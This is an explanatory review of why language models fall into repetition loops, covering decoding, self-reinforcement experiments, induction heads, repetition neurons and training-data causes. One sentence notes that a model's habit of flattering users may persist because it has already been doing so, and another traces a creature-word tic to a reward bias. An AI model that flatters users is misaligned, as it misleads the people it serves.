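# Self-reinforcing loops in language model generation: how models get stuck and how to get them out

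## How a model's own output can trap it

A large language model writes its text one small piece at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next piece. Sometimes this arrangement traps it. What it has just written makes the same words more likely to come next, and the model never gets out. A blank page in an 1881 volume of a Russian entomology journal had this effect on OvisOCR2, a model that transcribes scanned pages. Its output began:

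> The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.

Van Strien (2026) reports in *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* that the model wrote the same sentence 1,490 times. It stopped partway through the last copy only because it had reached its output limit. This is a loop, a stretch of generation in which a model's earlier output keeps making the same output more likely. Loops waste computation and leave the user without an answer. They also raise the question of whether a model that has started to misbehave in a conversation continues for a similar reason.

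### How a model generates text

Language models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The context is all the text the model can use, which is the user's prompt plus every token generated so far. The system produces each new token in four steps.

1. The network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.
2. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.
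3. A sampling rule picks one token.
4. The system appends that token to the context and starts again.

The softmax contains a setting called the temperature, *T*. If token *v* has logit $z_v$, its probability is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only two tokens are in the running and their logits differ by 2. At a temperature of 1 the favourite gets 88% of the probability. At 0.5 it gets 98%, and at 2 only 73%. Greedy decoding is the limiting case: the system always takes the most probable token, so chance plays no part. Truncation sampling sits in between, discarding the unlikely tokens and drawing at random from the rest. Researchers measure how spread out the probabilities are by their entropy, which is zero when one token is certain.

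Nothing in these four steps compares the paragraph just written with the one before it.

The network is usually a transformer, a stack of layers that processes a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token in the context. Each layer adds to the residual stream through two kinds of component. An attention head weights each earlier position by how well it matches the current one, and adds information from those positions in proportion to their weights. A feed-forward neuron works on one position at a time. It becomes active when the residual stream there contains a certain pattern, and adds a fixed contribution scaled by how active it is. After the last layer, the model computes the logits from the final token's residual stream.

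Attention heads match positions using two sets of numbers, queries and keys, and bring over information in a third set, the values. The system stores keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for the whole context with every new token. The cache adds no information, since the tokens already determine its contents. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can affect later ones only through attention, so whatever sustains a loop must involve attention, even if neurons then amplify the effect.

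A language model in a loop never returns to an earlier state, as a looping machine would, because its context grows with every token. The thousandth fox sentence has 999 others in front of it. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that this growing context strengthens the loop, though in principle it could have ended it. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, they showed that the probability of a phrase rose each time it was repeated in the context. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, including phrases picked at random.

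### What models get stuck on

The fox case is a verbatim loop, in which exactly the same sequence of tokens repeats. In a soft loop, part of the text keeps changing but the model keeps giving the same answer. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked E2B, one of Google's Gemma 4 models, to list the 88 official constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly right. Every entry from 48 on was Volans, though the numbering continued correctly to 88. Van Strien saw something similar in transcriptions of old books, where a counter goes up beside one or two letters for hundreds of lines.

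A model can keep repeating itself even after it has labeled the repetition. *What gets a reasoning model stuck on one result?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes someone asking GPT-5.4-mini to recommend a tool for drawing dependency graphs. The model suggested Repotoire, then suggested it again as the second option, and again after that, with accurate remarks in between such as "already used, so move on".

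Reasoning can loop in the same way. In non-convergent self-correction, a model revises the same uncertain point over and over in different words without reaching an answer. Lazaridis and colleagues describe the largest Gemma 4 model they tested generating thousands of tokens about the title of a single television episode, writing that it would start over and then returning to the same title. Some of these runs eventually became verbatim loops.

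Other studies have found the same drift from repeated ideas to repeated words. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave a small model a competition problem about sorting letters into two-letter words. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then derived the same fact about the words several times in different ways, and finally repeated one statement endlessly. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, grouped a model's sentences by its internal activations and found that the sentences were already cycling through the same few groups while their wording still differed. So these kinds of loop are partly stages of one process, and a verbatim loop may have begun before the wording started to repeat.

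A model can also repeat a mistake. On another problem that Pipis and colleagues used, the model had to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. It misapplied the test for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and restarted its analysis, then made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several more times. Unlike a model that restates one fact, this one moved forward on every pass. In a milder form, called self-conditioning, earlier mistakes in the context make further mistakes more common.

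The idea extends further, to conversations that get stuck on one topic and to behaviours, such as flattering the user, that continue because the model has already been doing them. No fixed string repeats in these cases, so counting phrases will not find them. It is also much less clear that the same feedback causes them.

Papers use the phrase "doom loop" for different problems. Liquid AI, which builds small models, uses it in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) for verbatim loops, in which a model repeats a span until it runs out of context. Lazaridis and colleagues use "doom looping" for self-correction that doesn't converge, and call the verbatim kind a "tight loop". The difference matters when judging a claimed fix, because Liquid AI counts a loop only when a section repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters. That test would miss a model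 that keeps rephrasing its doubts.

Loop rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers define loops differently. Pipis and colleagues require some run of 30 tokens to appear at least 20 times, while Holtzman and colleagues counted any text that ended with a short phrase three times in a row. When Lazaridis and colleagues ran two detectors on one model's answers to the same 400 prompts, Liquid AI's detector flagged 181 answers and their own flagged 74.

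### From GPT-2 to reasoning models

Holtzman and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention. They had GPT-2 Large, then a leading model, continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a loop, compared with 0.22% under plain random sampling from the model's probabilities and 0.28% for text written by people.

Beam search also produces loops, even though it searches more thoroughly than greedy decoding, which looks only one token ahead. It keeps several promising continuations and favours the one that is most probable as a whole. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave the text from beam search a far higher probability per token than human writing, so the repetition came from the model's probabilities rather than from a failure of the search. They suspected that this happens because people avoid stating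 the obvious, so good prose keeps departing from the most predictable next word. They concluded that larger models trained in the same way were unlikely to solve the problem.

That forecast held up fairly well. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) tested a family of models of increasing size and found that repetition fell steeply up to 6.7 billion parameters but little beyond that. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal. Instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests paired with good answers, helped more. Tuning Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a standard instruction dataset, reduced the share of repeated two-word sequences in its output from 47.79% to 15.08%.

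The change seems to have come from the low repetition in the Alpaca answers, not from the instruction format. When Li and colleagues tuned on an instruction set built from Wikipedia text, which contains more repetition than Alpaca, the figure was still 54.10%.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, likewise found that the chat version of Llama 2 repeated itself much less than the base version, even under greedy decoding. Its predictions were also much more concentrated, with an average entropy on news text of 0.52, compared with 2.37 for the base version. Low entropy is therefore not itself the fault, although entropy does drop towards zero inside a loop.

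Severe looping returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Pipis and colleagues found that, under greedy decoding, one small model looped in 30% of its answers to competition problems.

The problem still occurs in ordinary work. The fox example comes from a test set described on the *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, which compares models on 2,165 pages that experts transcribed by hand from six old natural-history volumes. Van Strien reports that in the November 2026 results, 19 of the 26 models got stuck on at least one page, and the worst got stuck on more than 6% of them. The models differ most on nearly empty pages. A model that hits its output limit has not always looped. In a separate run on historical newspapers, 190 pages hit the limit, and more than half of those were dense pages with too much text to fit.

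General-purpose models can also get stuck in loops. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested open models of modest size with default settings, comparing prompts for ordinary prose with prompts for structured output, such as data records. Qwen3-4B never looped on the prose but looped in 21% of the structured generations. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of the prose generations and 16% of the structured ones. Structured text legitimately repeats field names and punctuation, which may be part of the reason it carries more risk.

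### Loops in the context and habits in the weights

A model can also overuse a word without being in a loop. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training.

ChatGPT used to offer a personality setting called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a scoring system rates highly, and the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour answers with creature words. OpenAI found this bias in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. As goblin mentions became more common under the Nerdy setting, they also rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

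OpenAI attributes the tic to a feedback loop. Some rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. When developers reuse the model's answers as training examples, the next round of training strengthens it further. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

Here too, a model's own output fed back into it, but through the weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. The goblins built up over several generations of models, while the fox loop built up within a single response. Starting a new conversation is a quick way to tell the two apart, because an empty context ends a loop but doesn't change a trained habit. The repairs also differ. To remove the goblins, OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training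 before anyone found the cause, so for that model OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

Both can also occur in one response. Van Strien mentions that three other models wrote the same fox sentence once on a blank page and then stopped. A stock sentence that four models produce for an empty page very probably comes from their training, but the looping model's other 1,489 copies must be due to the context.

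## Why each repetition makes the next more likely

As OvisOCR2 repeated the fox sentence when given a blank page, only the number of copies in its context changed. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how much that number matters by pasting repeated sentences into a model's context and recording the probability of every token. Holtzman and colleagues had already noticed that the probability rises with each repetition, which Xu, Liu and colleagues call the self-reinforcement effect.

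### Repeating a sentence by hand

When a model first reaches "I love" in the sentence "I love oranges", it gives "oranges" a modest probability. If the context already contains one copy of the sentence, the model has an example of what follows "I love". Xu and colleagues compared the probabilities in these two cases, then kept adding copies, up to 100.

Their model had 750 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 Large, and they had trained it on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, using three measures:

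- **Average token probability (TP)** is the mean probability of the sentence's tokens. For a sentence of *L* tokens with *n* copies already in front of it,

$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p(x_l \mid n \text{ copies},\, x_1,\dots,x_{l-1})$$

- **Rate of increased token probability (IP)** is the share of tokens that are more probable than they were the first time.
- **Winner rate (WR)** is the share of tokens that have become more probable and are also the model's top choice. Greedy decoding would pick these tokens.

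Some invented numbers show how the measures differ.

| | I | love | oranges | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier copy | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| One earlier copy | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The average token probability (TP) rises from 0.18 to 0.53. The share of tokens that became more probable (IP) is 75%, because the full stop became slightly less probable. If "The" has a probability of 0.35 at the start of the sentence, "I" is not the top choice there, so only "love" and "oranges" are winners and the winner rate (WR) is 50%.

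In the real experiment, IP was above 90% after a single copy for all three kinds of text. All three measures rose further with more copies, then levelled off. In the human-written text of Wikitext-103, by contrast, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

The effect also depends on the sentence's initial probability. Xu and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five equal groups by initial probability, and the more probable groups ended up with higher TP and WR. Random strings gained less than real sentences. This makes greedy decoding more prone to the effect, because it tends to write probable sentences.

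Xu and colleagues repeated sentences by hand mainly to learn whether the effect applies to any text or only to text that the model would have written itself. Random strings showed the effect too, so it isn't limited to text the model would have written. Natural loops would also have been awkward to measure, because a model doesn't always fall into one, and when it does, the copies often differ slightly, so their tokens no longer line up. Xu and colleagues did look at one natural loop, a sentence about a lunar crater, and the probability of the word "located" climbed in the same way.

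Loops made by hand start differently from natural ones, though. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences. Under greedy decoding, 82% of the continuations fell into repetition. They then took each repeating passage, removed the text before it and showed the model two copies of the passage alone. The model produced the same text in both cases, but assigned it much lower probabilities at first in the hand-made version. Those probabilities then rose steeply, and after several cycles the two versions looked alike. Pasting in copies therefore exaggerates the rise, because a natural loop is already probable on its first pass.

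### How general the effect is

Much larger models show the effect too. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that repeating a sentence ten times greatly raised its probability in every model they tested, from 125 million to 65 billion parameters. When they repeated "Answer is A" to a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. The probability of random strings also approached 1, unlike in Xu's experiment. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models and far more training data could explain the difference.

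Another experiment tested how small a self-reinforcing pattern can be. It kept two tokens of a random string fixed and replaced all the others at each repetition. The second fixed token still became more likely to follow the first with every repetition. When the two were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from near zero to about 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the size of the gap made little difference. A loop can therefore continue with only a word or two repeated exactly, which may be how a soft loop persists while its list numbers change.

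The reinforcement was stronger in larger models. Yet Li and colleagues found that larger models repeat themselves less, at least up to a point. Both findings can be true if larger models are less likely to write the first few repetitions but more likely to keep repeating once those are in the text.

Later studies have found similar effects. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models with some weights removed to save computation, describes the same test with the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place." The token probabilities quickly reached their ceiling. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) covers models that listen and talk at the same time. In one of them, PersonaPlex, the word that came to dominate a loop was already becoming more frequent before the loop began. To test whether the earlier uses caused the later ones, the researchers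 inserted "purple", a word that had not come up in the conversation, and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. The more times they had inserted it, the more often the model said it.

However, repeating a word too many times can make it less likely to appear in a new sentence. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, put up to 30 copies of a noun in the context and measured the noun's probability in two places. Immediately after the copies, the probability rose and levelled off, as expected. In a new sentence after them, it usually rose and then fell. In 12 of the 13 models, the average probability there began to fall before 30 copies. In Qwen2.5-14B, it was 0.223 after 3 copies and 0.065 after 30.

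The copies still had a strong effect. When Wang removed them for four models, the noun's probability in the new sentence fell below 0.001. But the effect is strongest when the model can continue the pattern immediately, and starting a different sentence weakens it.

### Words that many others lead to

An earlier theory explains loops without any reinforcement. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) begins with a Markov chain, a simplified generator that chooses each word based only on the word before it. Under greedy decoding, each word always has the same successor, so once any word recurs, the text that followed it the first time repeats. Because the vocabulary is finite, some word must eventually recur unless the text ends first, and the generator then loops indefinitely.

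If the generator picks words at random instead, repetition depends on its table of transition probabilities, *B*, where $B_{ij}$ is the probability that word *j* follows word *i*. Fu and colleagues defined an average repetition probability:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\mathrm{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

Here *n* is the vocabulary size and $\zeta$ is the share of entries in *B* that are above zero, so $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word. Each diagonal entry of $B^k$ is the probability of returning to the same word after *k* steps, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The exponent is 2*k* because a repetition means following the same *k*-step loop twice. Dividing by $(\zeta n)^k$ adjusts for the number of possible routes, since a generator with many possible next words is less likely to take the same route twice.

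Fu and colleagues then derived an upper limit on *R* that rises with a word's inflow. The inflow of word *j* is $\sum_i B_{ij}$, the sum of its probabilities after every possible preceding word. The average inflow can't exceed 1, but a word that often follows hundreds of others can have a much higher one. Text keeps returning to such words, and each return is another chance to repeat the same sequence. They concluded that language itself causes repetition.

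A higher upper limit on repetition allows more of it but doesn't guarantee it, so the theory needed a test. Researchers merged common pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens, which lowers the inflow, and trained a language model on the result. They tuned this model and an unmerged one to write text about as predictable as human writing. In the merged model's text, 18.0% of words had already occurred shortly before, compared with 25.4% for the unmerged model.

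Generation may drift towards common tokens, whatever their inflow. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, let models see only their last two tokens, always took the top choice, and recorded which token most of 96 random starts ended on. This token was in the top tenth for inflow in 12 of the 13 models that allowed a comparison, but common tokens tend to have high inflow anyway. Compared with 50 tokens of similar frequency, the typical end token ranked only at the 32nd percentile for inflow.

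A more basic problem is that a Markov chain has no long context, so the probability of "A" after "is" would be the same on the hundredth pass as on the first. Fu and colleagues extended their result to real language models by assuming that the transition table at each step differs from a fixed table only by small random amounts that average out to zero. Self-reinforcement breaks that assumption, because the changes are large and all favour the repeated text. Xu and colleagues make much the same objection. The theory can't explain why leaving a loop gets harder with each repetition, though it could still help explain why generation first returns to a phrase.

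### Repetition in the training data

Li and colleagues trace the problem to repetition in the training data. They sorted the passages in each of five datasets by how repetitive they were, divided each dataset into six parts of equal length, and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training data.

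The parts could have differed in other ways too, so the researchers ran a controlled test, which they call repetition dropout. They trained GPT-2 on a whole dataset but randomly hid repeated phrases from its attention, so that it often had to predict the next word without them. For comparison, they trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen tokens hidden. All the models then generated text by greedy decoding.

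| Training on Wikitext-103 | Repeated two-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.05% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.33% | 23.50 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.78% | 28.26 |
| Text by people | 3.56% | n/a |

Hiding the repeated phrases removed most of the repetition from the output, but it also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary writing.

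Copying seems to help models predict text. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier mentions of a word from an ordinary GPT-2, words tied to the topic of the passage became clearly less probable, while grammatical words such as "the" hardly changed. An article about generals will mention generals again, and a model that uses the earlier mentions predicts the later ones better. Yan and colleagues found that in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a stretch of text, the more likely it was to appear again. For single words, then, self-reinforcement reflects a real pattern in the training data. Models seem to extend it to whole sentences, which people hardly ever repeat back to back.

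Li and colleagues argue that this also accounts for high inflow. Many of the pairs that Fu's method merges also repeat within a passage. Merging only those pairs, which make up 8.1% of the words, left 43.62% of two-word sequences repeated, close to the 41.91% from the full method. Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs left 52.41% repeated, which is more than with no merging.

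They also regard self-reinforcement as a by-product of learning from repetitive text. That seems to explain where the tendency comes from, but the reinforcement itself still happens within each response. Repetition dropout limits what attention can use without changing the training text, so its success fits equally well with the idea that loops depend on copying mechanisms inside the network.

Training data doesn't fully determine whether a model gets stuck. Vera Zúñiga compared two families of models, Pythia and GPT-Neo, trained on the same text. In six of the seven models, the most common end token was a line break. The Pythia models then produced line breaks forever, while the GPT-Neo models almost always went on to other tokens. The difference held across a wide range of sizes, so something other than the text and the number of parameters must have caused it. It is unclear how far this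 applies to ordinary generation, because the models saw only two tokens at a time, and putting just nine more in front can change the result.

### What happens to entropy in a loop

As the repeated tokens take up more of the probability, less is left for anything else. Entropy puts a number on this:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

Entropy is measured in bits. If only two tokens are possible and each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If one of them has a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 0.99 it is 0.08 bits.

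A small increase in each token's probability can make a model much more likely to repeat a whole sentence, because the probabilities multiply. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, random sampling reproduces the whole sentence 35% of the time. At 0.99, it does so 90% of the time, and each new copy can raise the probabilities further.

Reasoning models make this change abruptly. Duan and colleagues tracked entropy in two of them, Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Entropy went up and down from token to token during normal reasoning, then dropped sharply towards zero when a verbatim loop began.

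The model's hidden states, which are the contents of the residual stream at each layer, also became more alike as the loop went on. For a token that came up in every cycle, such as the "But" at the start of a paragraph, the cosine similarity between its hidden states in one cycle and the next came close to 1.0 deep in the loop, meaning that they pointed in almost exactly the same direction. The distance between them also almost vanished.

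Nearly identical hidden states give nearly identical predictions. The context keeps growing, but one more copy of the repeated text hardly changes what the model computes. This may also be why the curves that Xu and colleagues measured level off.

### Does low entropy cause the loop?

Low entropy and a highly probable next token are largely the same fact, so one can't simply cause the other. Whether low entropy helps to keep a loop going depends on how the system picks tokens. Under random sampling it does, because the model rarely draws a token that would break the pattern. Greedy decoding takes the top token whether its probability is 0.3 or 0.99, so entropy has no effect on the text. Greedy decoding still produces loops, and entropy still falls in them, but the fall doesn't keep them going.

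Low entropy is a poor explanation of how loops start. The chat version of Llama 2 suggests this, since it has low entropy but is less repetitive. In the reasoning models that Duan and colleagues studied, the stretch just before a loop of repeated sentences contained unusually many words such as "But" and "Wait", where entropy was high because the model's next step was very uncertain. Entropy fell sharply only when the verbatim repetition began.

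An experiment on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, separates entropy from repetition more directly. A researcher switched off the model's six strongest induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. The local repetition rate, which measures how often tokens recur within a short window, rose by 0.31 on average, even though removing heads that copy might be expected to lower it. Switching off other heads at random changed the rate by only −0.02. Restoring the original activations undid almost all of the increase.

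Overall entropy also rose slightly, so the model became more repetitive even as its predictions became less certain. When heads were switched off one at a time, entropy fell, but in most cases repetition hardly changed. GPT-2 Medium also became more repetitive without its induction heads, though by less. Words recurring within about 20 tokens are not yet a loop, and both models are small by current standards. Even so, the results show that repetition can increase without a fall in entropy and doesn't always increase when entropy falls.

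## Heads and neurons that copy earlier text

GPT-2 Small repeated itself more after a researcher switched off its strongest induction heads. This result is puzzling because these heads copy earlier text, and a model stuck in a loop is copying its own earlier text.

### How an induction head copies

An induction head follows a simple rule. If B came after A earlier in the context, then another A makes B more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate it with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads in different layers work together to promote "sat":

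1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the position after it. The residual stream at "sat" now records that "cat" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the query of the induction head at the second "cat" matches positions that have "cat" recorded as the token before. The position of "sat" matches, so the head gives it a large attention weight.
3. The head brings over the value from that position, which raises the logit of "sat".
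4. If the sampling rule picks "sat", the same steps promote "on", then "the", and so on through the sentence.

Without the record made in the earlier layer, a head would match "cat" with the first "cat" and copy that word instead of the one after it. A model with only one layer has no induction heads because the record has to exist before the search can use it.

Researchers can identify these heads by testing where they attend. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test that uses 1,000 common tokens followed by the same 1,000 tokens in the same order. Each head gets an induction score:

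$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

Here *N* is 1,000, and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight the head gives to position *j* when the model is at position *i*. The first token of the second copy, at position *N* + 1, also appears at position 1, so position 2 holds the token that followed it in the first copy. The other terms follow the same pattern. A head that always put all its attention on the token that came next in the first copy would score 1. The score measures only where a head attends, so testing whether the head changes the output takes a separate experiment.

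### How copying feeds a loop

The rule works for any A and B, even two tokens that never occur together in the training text. So a model can continue a story about a character with an invented name, or reuse a variable name that a programmer has just made up. Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads provide much of a model's in-context learning, which is its ability to use earlier text to better predict later text without any change to its weights.

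"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training and found that the ability to use earlier text to predict later tokens appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, just as induction heads formed. Switching heads off in small models without feed-forward neurons gave strong evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability, but the evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

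Some heads in larger models also seem to make approximate matches. When a text appears in two languages, for example, such a head can match a word with its earlier translation, then make the translation of the word that followed there more likely. This could in principle help a loop continue despite small changes in wording.

The rule applies regardless of who wrote the earlier text or how often the model has already copied it. Once a sentence is in the context, every token except the last is followed by another token from the sentence. A second copy directly after the first gives the last token a successor too. The heads then make another copy more likely, and that copy adds one more example for the next.

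Extra copies can also strengthen the signal. A head's attention weights come from a softmax over positions, so several matching positions together get a larger share than one would. Suppose that a sentence of *L* tokens has appeared *n* times, that the context contains *M* other tokens, and that a matching position scores *s* higher than the rest. The total weight on the matching positions is

$$w = \frac{n e^{s}}{n e^{s} + n(L-1) + M}$$

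With invented values of *s* = 5, *L* = 10 and *M* = 300, the matching positions get 32% of the attention after one copy, 58% after three, 79% after ten and 93% after a hundred, with an upper limit of about 94%. The token probabilities that Xu and colleagues measured also rose quickly and then levelled off.

Real heads vary in how they spread attention over repeated text, though. When Qwen2.5-1.5B processed seven copies of a phrase from *Richard III*, one induction head spread its attention roughly evenly over the copies, as in the calculation. Another head in the same layer favoured the most recent copy, so older copies would add little to its signal.

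Vera Zúñiga cites a finding by Aoyama and Wilcox that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form. Repetition in the training data could therefore cause loops, as Li and colleagues argue, by leading the model to form induction heads that copy earlier text.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tested what happens when training doesn't reward this kind of copying. The researchers trained a model called HAPAX and excluded from its loss every token that an induction head could have predicted correctly. HAPAX was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and a variant was 89% less accurate. Both also did worse on all but one of the tasks that required picking an answer out of the context. The experiment measured how well the models copied repeated text, not how often they loop on their own.

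### When a few heads dominate the output

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* that a model gets stuck when its induction heads dominate the rest of the network. They call this dominance "toxicity".

They studied it by asking five models, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, to write a token a certain number of times, from 2 to 512. All five tended to write too many copies, and the excess grew dramatically as the requested number rose. The models were most likely to write too many copies of common words and numbers, but they often stopped too early with rare tokens.

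Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models were not simply miscounting doesn't quite follow from the fact that most of the errors were in the same direction. A model that had lost count would also write too many copies if one more copy was always the most probable continuation.

To measure how much each head contributes, they used activation patching, which moves activations from one run of a model into another. The model first reads a string of random tokens that contains the pair A B and ends with A, so that B is the correct continuation. It then reads a corrupted string with a random token in place of B. Finally, the researchers run the corrupted string again but give one head the activations it had in the clean run. The head's importance is the share of B's lost logit that this restores:

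$$I_h = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}(B) - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}(B)}{\ell_{\text{clean}}(B) - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}(B)}$$

If the logit of B is 12 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 5 after patching, then $I_h$ is 0.3, which means that patching that head alone restores 30% of the difference. Wang and colleagues classified the top 2% of heads by this measure as induction heads. Most of these heads were in the middle and deep layers.

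They then defined a toxicity ratio for each step *t* of generation, which compares the importance of the induction heads with that of all heads:

$$\tau_t = \frac{\sum_{h \in \text{induction}} |I_h^{(t)}|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |I_h^{(t)}|}$$

They call a step toxic when the ratio reaches 0.65, meaning 2% of heads account for at least 65% of the measured influence. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ratio rose sharply over 512 tokens of requested repetition but stayed fairly low when the model answered ordinary test questions. Entropy also fell faster in the toxic state, at a reported decay rate of 1.7, compared with 0.3 in normal generation.

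Wang and colleagues also offer proofs that toxicity sustains itself and makes entropy collapse, but these are less convincing than the measurements. The argument that toxicity persists is informal, and the argument about entropy assumes that the model starts each step with the highest possible entropy, whereas a model in a loop has very low entropy.

Their remedy weakens the induction heads as generation goes on, dividing each head's output by log(*t* + 2) at step *t*. With natural logarithms, a head keeps about 40% of its output at step 10, 22% at step 100 and 16% at step 512. The other heads are unchanged. Perplexity on general text rose only slightly, from 2.21 to 2.25.

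The remedy ended the runaway repetition but made the model stop far too early. In Wang and colleagues' results, the model produced only 118.9 copies when asked for 512, though they write that it could now follow requested counts of up to 512. Halving the heads' strength throughout didn't stop the repetition at all.

A third version, which divided the heads' output by *t*, produced 186.7 copies. This result is hard to reconcile with the theory, because the rule had cut the induction heads to 1% of their normal strength by step 100, yet the model went on to write dozens more copies. Something other than those heads must have been able to keep the repetition going, perhaps just the instruction to repeat.

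The rule also depends only on how much text the model has written, so it weakens useful copying late in a long answer even when the model isn't stuck in a loop.

Asking a model to repeat text many times is an imperfect model of a natural loop, because the model can also fail to keep repeating. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, studied models that couldn't keep repeating a single word and drifted into unrelated text. They link this failure to attention sinks, which are positions, usually the first token, that draw a large share of attention whatever their content.

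### Neurons that respond to repetition

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) used loops that models had fallen into by themselves. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models, three English and one Japanese, with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters each. A text qualified if the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They defined the start of the loop as the point where the sequence began for the second time.

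For every feed-forward neuron *n*, they compared the average activation over the 30 tokens before the onset with the average over the 30 tokens from the onset:

$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n^{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_n^{\text{before}}$$

The repetition neurons are the ones with the largest differences. Only a few of Gemma-2B's 294,912 neurons stood out. The activation of the strongest ones kept rising as the repetition continued. In all four models, the last layer held the most repetition neurons, with a smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons in the middle layers detect a repeating pattern and those in the last layer drive the model to copy it.

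A neuron that becomes active during repetition might only be responding to it, so Hiraoka and Inui also tested whether the repetition neurons help cause it. They took 100 new looping texts from each model and set these neurons to zero from the point where the loop began. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching off randomly chosen neurons was less effective.

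In one case, Gemma-2B was listing things people might love about their homes and got stuck repeating "The driveway?" With 600 repetition neurons switched off, it wrote "The driveway?" once and continued with normal prose about homes.

They then tried the reverse, adding 1.0 to the activation of the repetition neurons from the 51st token on in texts without loops. The more neurons they raised, the more texts began to loop. In one text, about kitchen sink drains, the model finished the sentence it was writing and then repeated sentences from before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to promote copying in general, rather than particular words that are easy to repeat.

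Raising the activations of random neurons also caused loops, but fewer. Some loops may therefore come from disturbing the network in general rather than from repetition neurons in particular.

Hiraoka and Inui estimate that the neurons are responsible for roughly 30% of the repetition problem, and they leave the rest unexplained. The estimate may be too high for larger models. Switching the neurons off prevented fewer loops in Gemma-7B than in Gemma-2B, although switching them on still caused many loops in Gemma-7B.

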